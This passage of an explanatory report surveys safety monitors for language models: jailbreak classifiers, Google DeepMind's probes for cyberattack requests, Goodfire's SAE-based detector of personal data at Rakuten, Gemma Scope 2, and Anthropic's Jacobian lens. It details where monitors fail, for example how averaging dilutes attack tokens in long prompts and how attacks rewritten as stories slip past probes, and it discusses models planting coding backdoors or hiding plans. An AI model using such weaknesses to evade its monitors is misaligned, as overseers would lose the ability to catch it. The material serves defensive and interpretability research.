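Anthropic has since accepted more false alarms in some areas as its models have become more capable. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, warns that the classifiers will keep blocking some harmless or borderline uses out of caution. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, says the company is keeping a "temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks" while it works on the false-positive rate.

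### Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattacks

Google DeepMind also uses probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for requests for help with cyberattacks. They report that their findings informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini, but they do not say which design those probes use. The detectors they compared did not include SAE features. Four of the seven researchers had worked on the 2025 study in which a linear probe beat SAE features.

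The group's choice of threshold shows how strongly a product team wants to avoid false alarms. Its overall error score gives a weight of 50 to the false alarm rate on ordinary requests, 5 to the rate of missed attacks, and 2 to the false alarm rate on legitimate security questions. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. The group explains that real attacks are very rare and that occasionally flagging a security question by mistake is acceptable.

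A simple linear probe can miss an attack in a very long prompt because it averages its scores across all the tokens. Suppose 20 tokens that ask for an attack each score 10, and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code around them each score −1. The average is still almost exactly −1, so the probe does not flag the prompt. In the group's test, this kind of probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts.

Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids the dilution, but then one misleading token among 900,000 can cause a false alarm. One design of this kind flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The probe the group selected instead takes a weighted average over every stretch of 10 tokens and outputs the highest average, so a brief spike affects the result less. It also passes its input through a small neural network first, so it is not strictly a linear probe.

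| Detector | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge the request | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The selected probe missed more than two in five of the disguised attacks, in which another model had rewritten a harmful request as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better but costs over 10,000 times as much to run. The cheapest good solution was to rely on the probe when its score was very high or very low and send the 8% or so of cases in between to Gemini. This had a lower error than either method alone, although the error bars are wide and the figures come from Google's own data.

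These monitors protect against dangerous users. Google DeepMind's probes check only the request, and Anthropic's system targets information about weapons. Neither would detect a buffer overflow in a function that a model wrote for an honest customer.

### A deployed detector built on SAE features

The Japanese internet company Rakuten uses SAE features in a product. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a detector for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents, so that Rakuten can filter them out before processing the messages further. Goodfire calls this the first known case of a business using SAEs as a safeguard for a language model.

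The detector uses the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that runs alongside the one answering the customer. Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 features on a middle layer. A random forest then uses the feature strengths at each token to predict whether that token is personal data and, if so, what kind. For privacy reasons, the training examples were all artificial, but the detector had to work on real messages in English and Japanese.

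Goodfire reports that features lost less accuracy than raw activations when going from artificial to real messages. Features also beat probes with a learned attention step. Smith and colleagues found the opposite for harmful requests. The possible reasons Goodfire suggests include a larger difference between training and real data, a smaller SAE, and Japanese text, which Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support. When the company tested each language separately, features had no advantage in English.

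The comparison also included DeBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task. DeBERTa found exactly the right stretch of text as often as the SAE detector, and it more often found at least half of each item. Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning is better in some settings. It argues for probes because a company can keep adding detectors to the same small model at almost no cost, but this is also true of probes that don't use an SAE.

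Large language models prompted to find personal data cost 10 to 500 times as much as the SAE detector, which reads Llama's activations, for similar accuracy. Llama had an F1 of 51% when prompted to do the same task, compared with 96% for the detector. The small model therefore held information that the prompt didn't draw out, though the gap is better evidence that prompting Llama works poorly than that features are valuable.

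This is the best evidence that SAE features can be practical in a product, and it has some relevance to code because a developer could also train a vulnerability detector on artificial examples and use it to mark individual tokens. But unlike a phone number, which is recognisable from the text itself, a missing check leaves no token to mark. The evidence also comes only from the two companies involved, one of which sells interpretability, and nobody else can test the detector on Rakuten's private messages.

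### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind has continued to release SAEs since it made basic research on them a lower priority. On December 19, 2025, it published *Gemma Scope 2*, which it describes as a suite of open tools to accelerate AI safety research. According to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025), the release includes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, under a licence that allows anyone to reuse them. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the output of part of the model from its input, so researchers can use it to trace how one feature leads to another.

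Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists a greater focus on chat models as one of the main improvements over the first Gemma Scope. Every SAE for a base model now has a counterpart that the team trained further for the chat version. Further training of this kind had helped in Smith and colleagues' test. The release also includes crosscoders, which find features shared by several layers.

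Google DeepMind generally offers SAEs to researchers who want to explore a model, and builds its product monitors from probes. Outside researchers benefit most from the SAEs, since they can use Gemma Scope 2 to do the kind of analysis on public models that Anthropic does in private. For example, someone could plant a coding backdoor in Gemma 3 and see whether other people find it with these SAEs.

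### Reading what a model could say

Anthropic has been developing alternatives to SAEs. In July 2026 it published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which proposes that some of a model's internal information has a special status. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares this information to the brain activity that people can describe and deliberately use, such as a plan for a shopping trip, as opposed to the processes that keep them upright.

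To find this information, the researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. According to Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, the lens measures an activation's average causal effect on the model's eventual outputs over many contexts, and so picks out concepts the model is "poised to verbalize". As a simplified example, suppose moving an activation one unit along some direction raises the later score of the word "backdoor" by 0.5 on average. If the current activation extends 4 units along that direction, the lens gives "backdoor" a reading of 2.

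The lens has a practical advantage over an SAE because its readings are already in words, so a researcher doesn't have to infer a label first. The logit lens also produces words, but it ignores the layers between the direction and the output, while an average over the actual effects accounts for them.

The lens looks for what a model could say, so it may miss processing that the model can't put into words. According to Anthropic, most processing stays outside the workspace. If a model planted a flaw as part of a plan, the lens might show the plan. If the model left out a check from habit, the lens might show nothing, but an SAE could in principle have a feature for the pattern.

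Activation oracles are even easier to use, because a researcher can ask them whether the model is hiding something. But an oracle is a language model and can give a fluent but wrong answer. An SAE feature at least comes with the texts that activate it, which anyone with access can read. To compare the three tools fairly, researchers would have to test them on the same models, some with planted flaws and some without, and count both the flaws each tool finds and its false positives.
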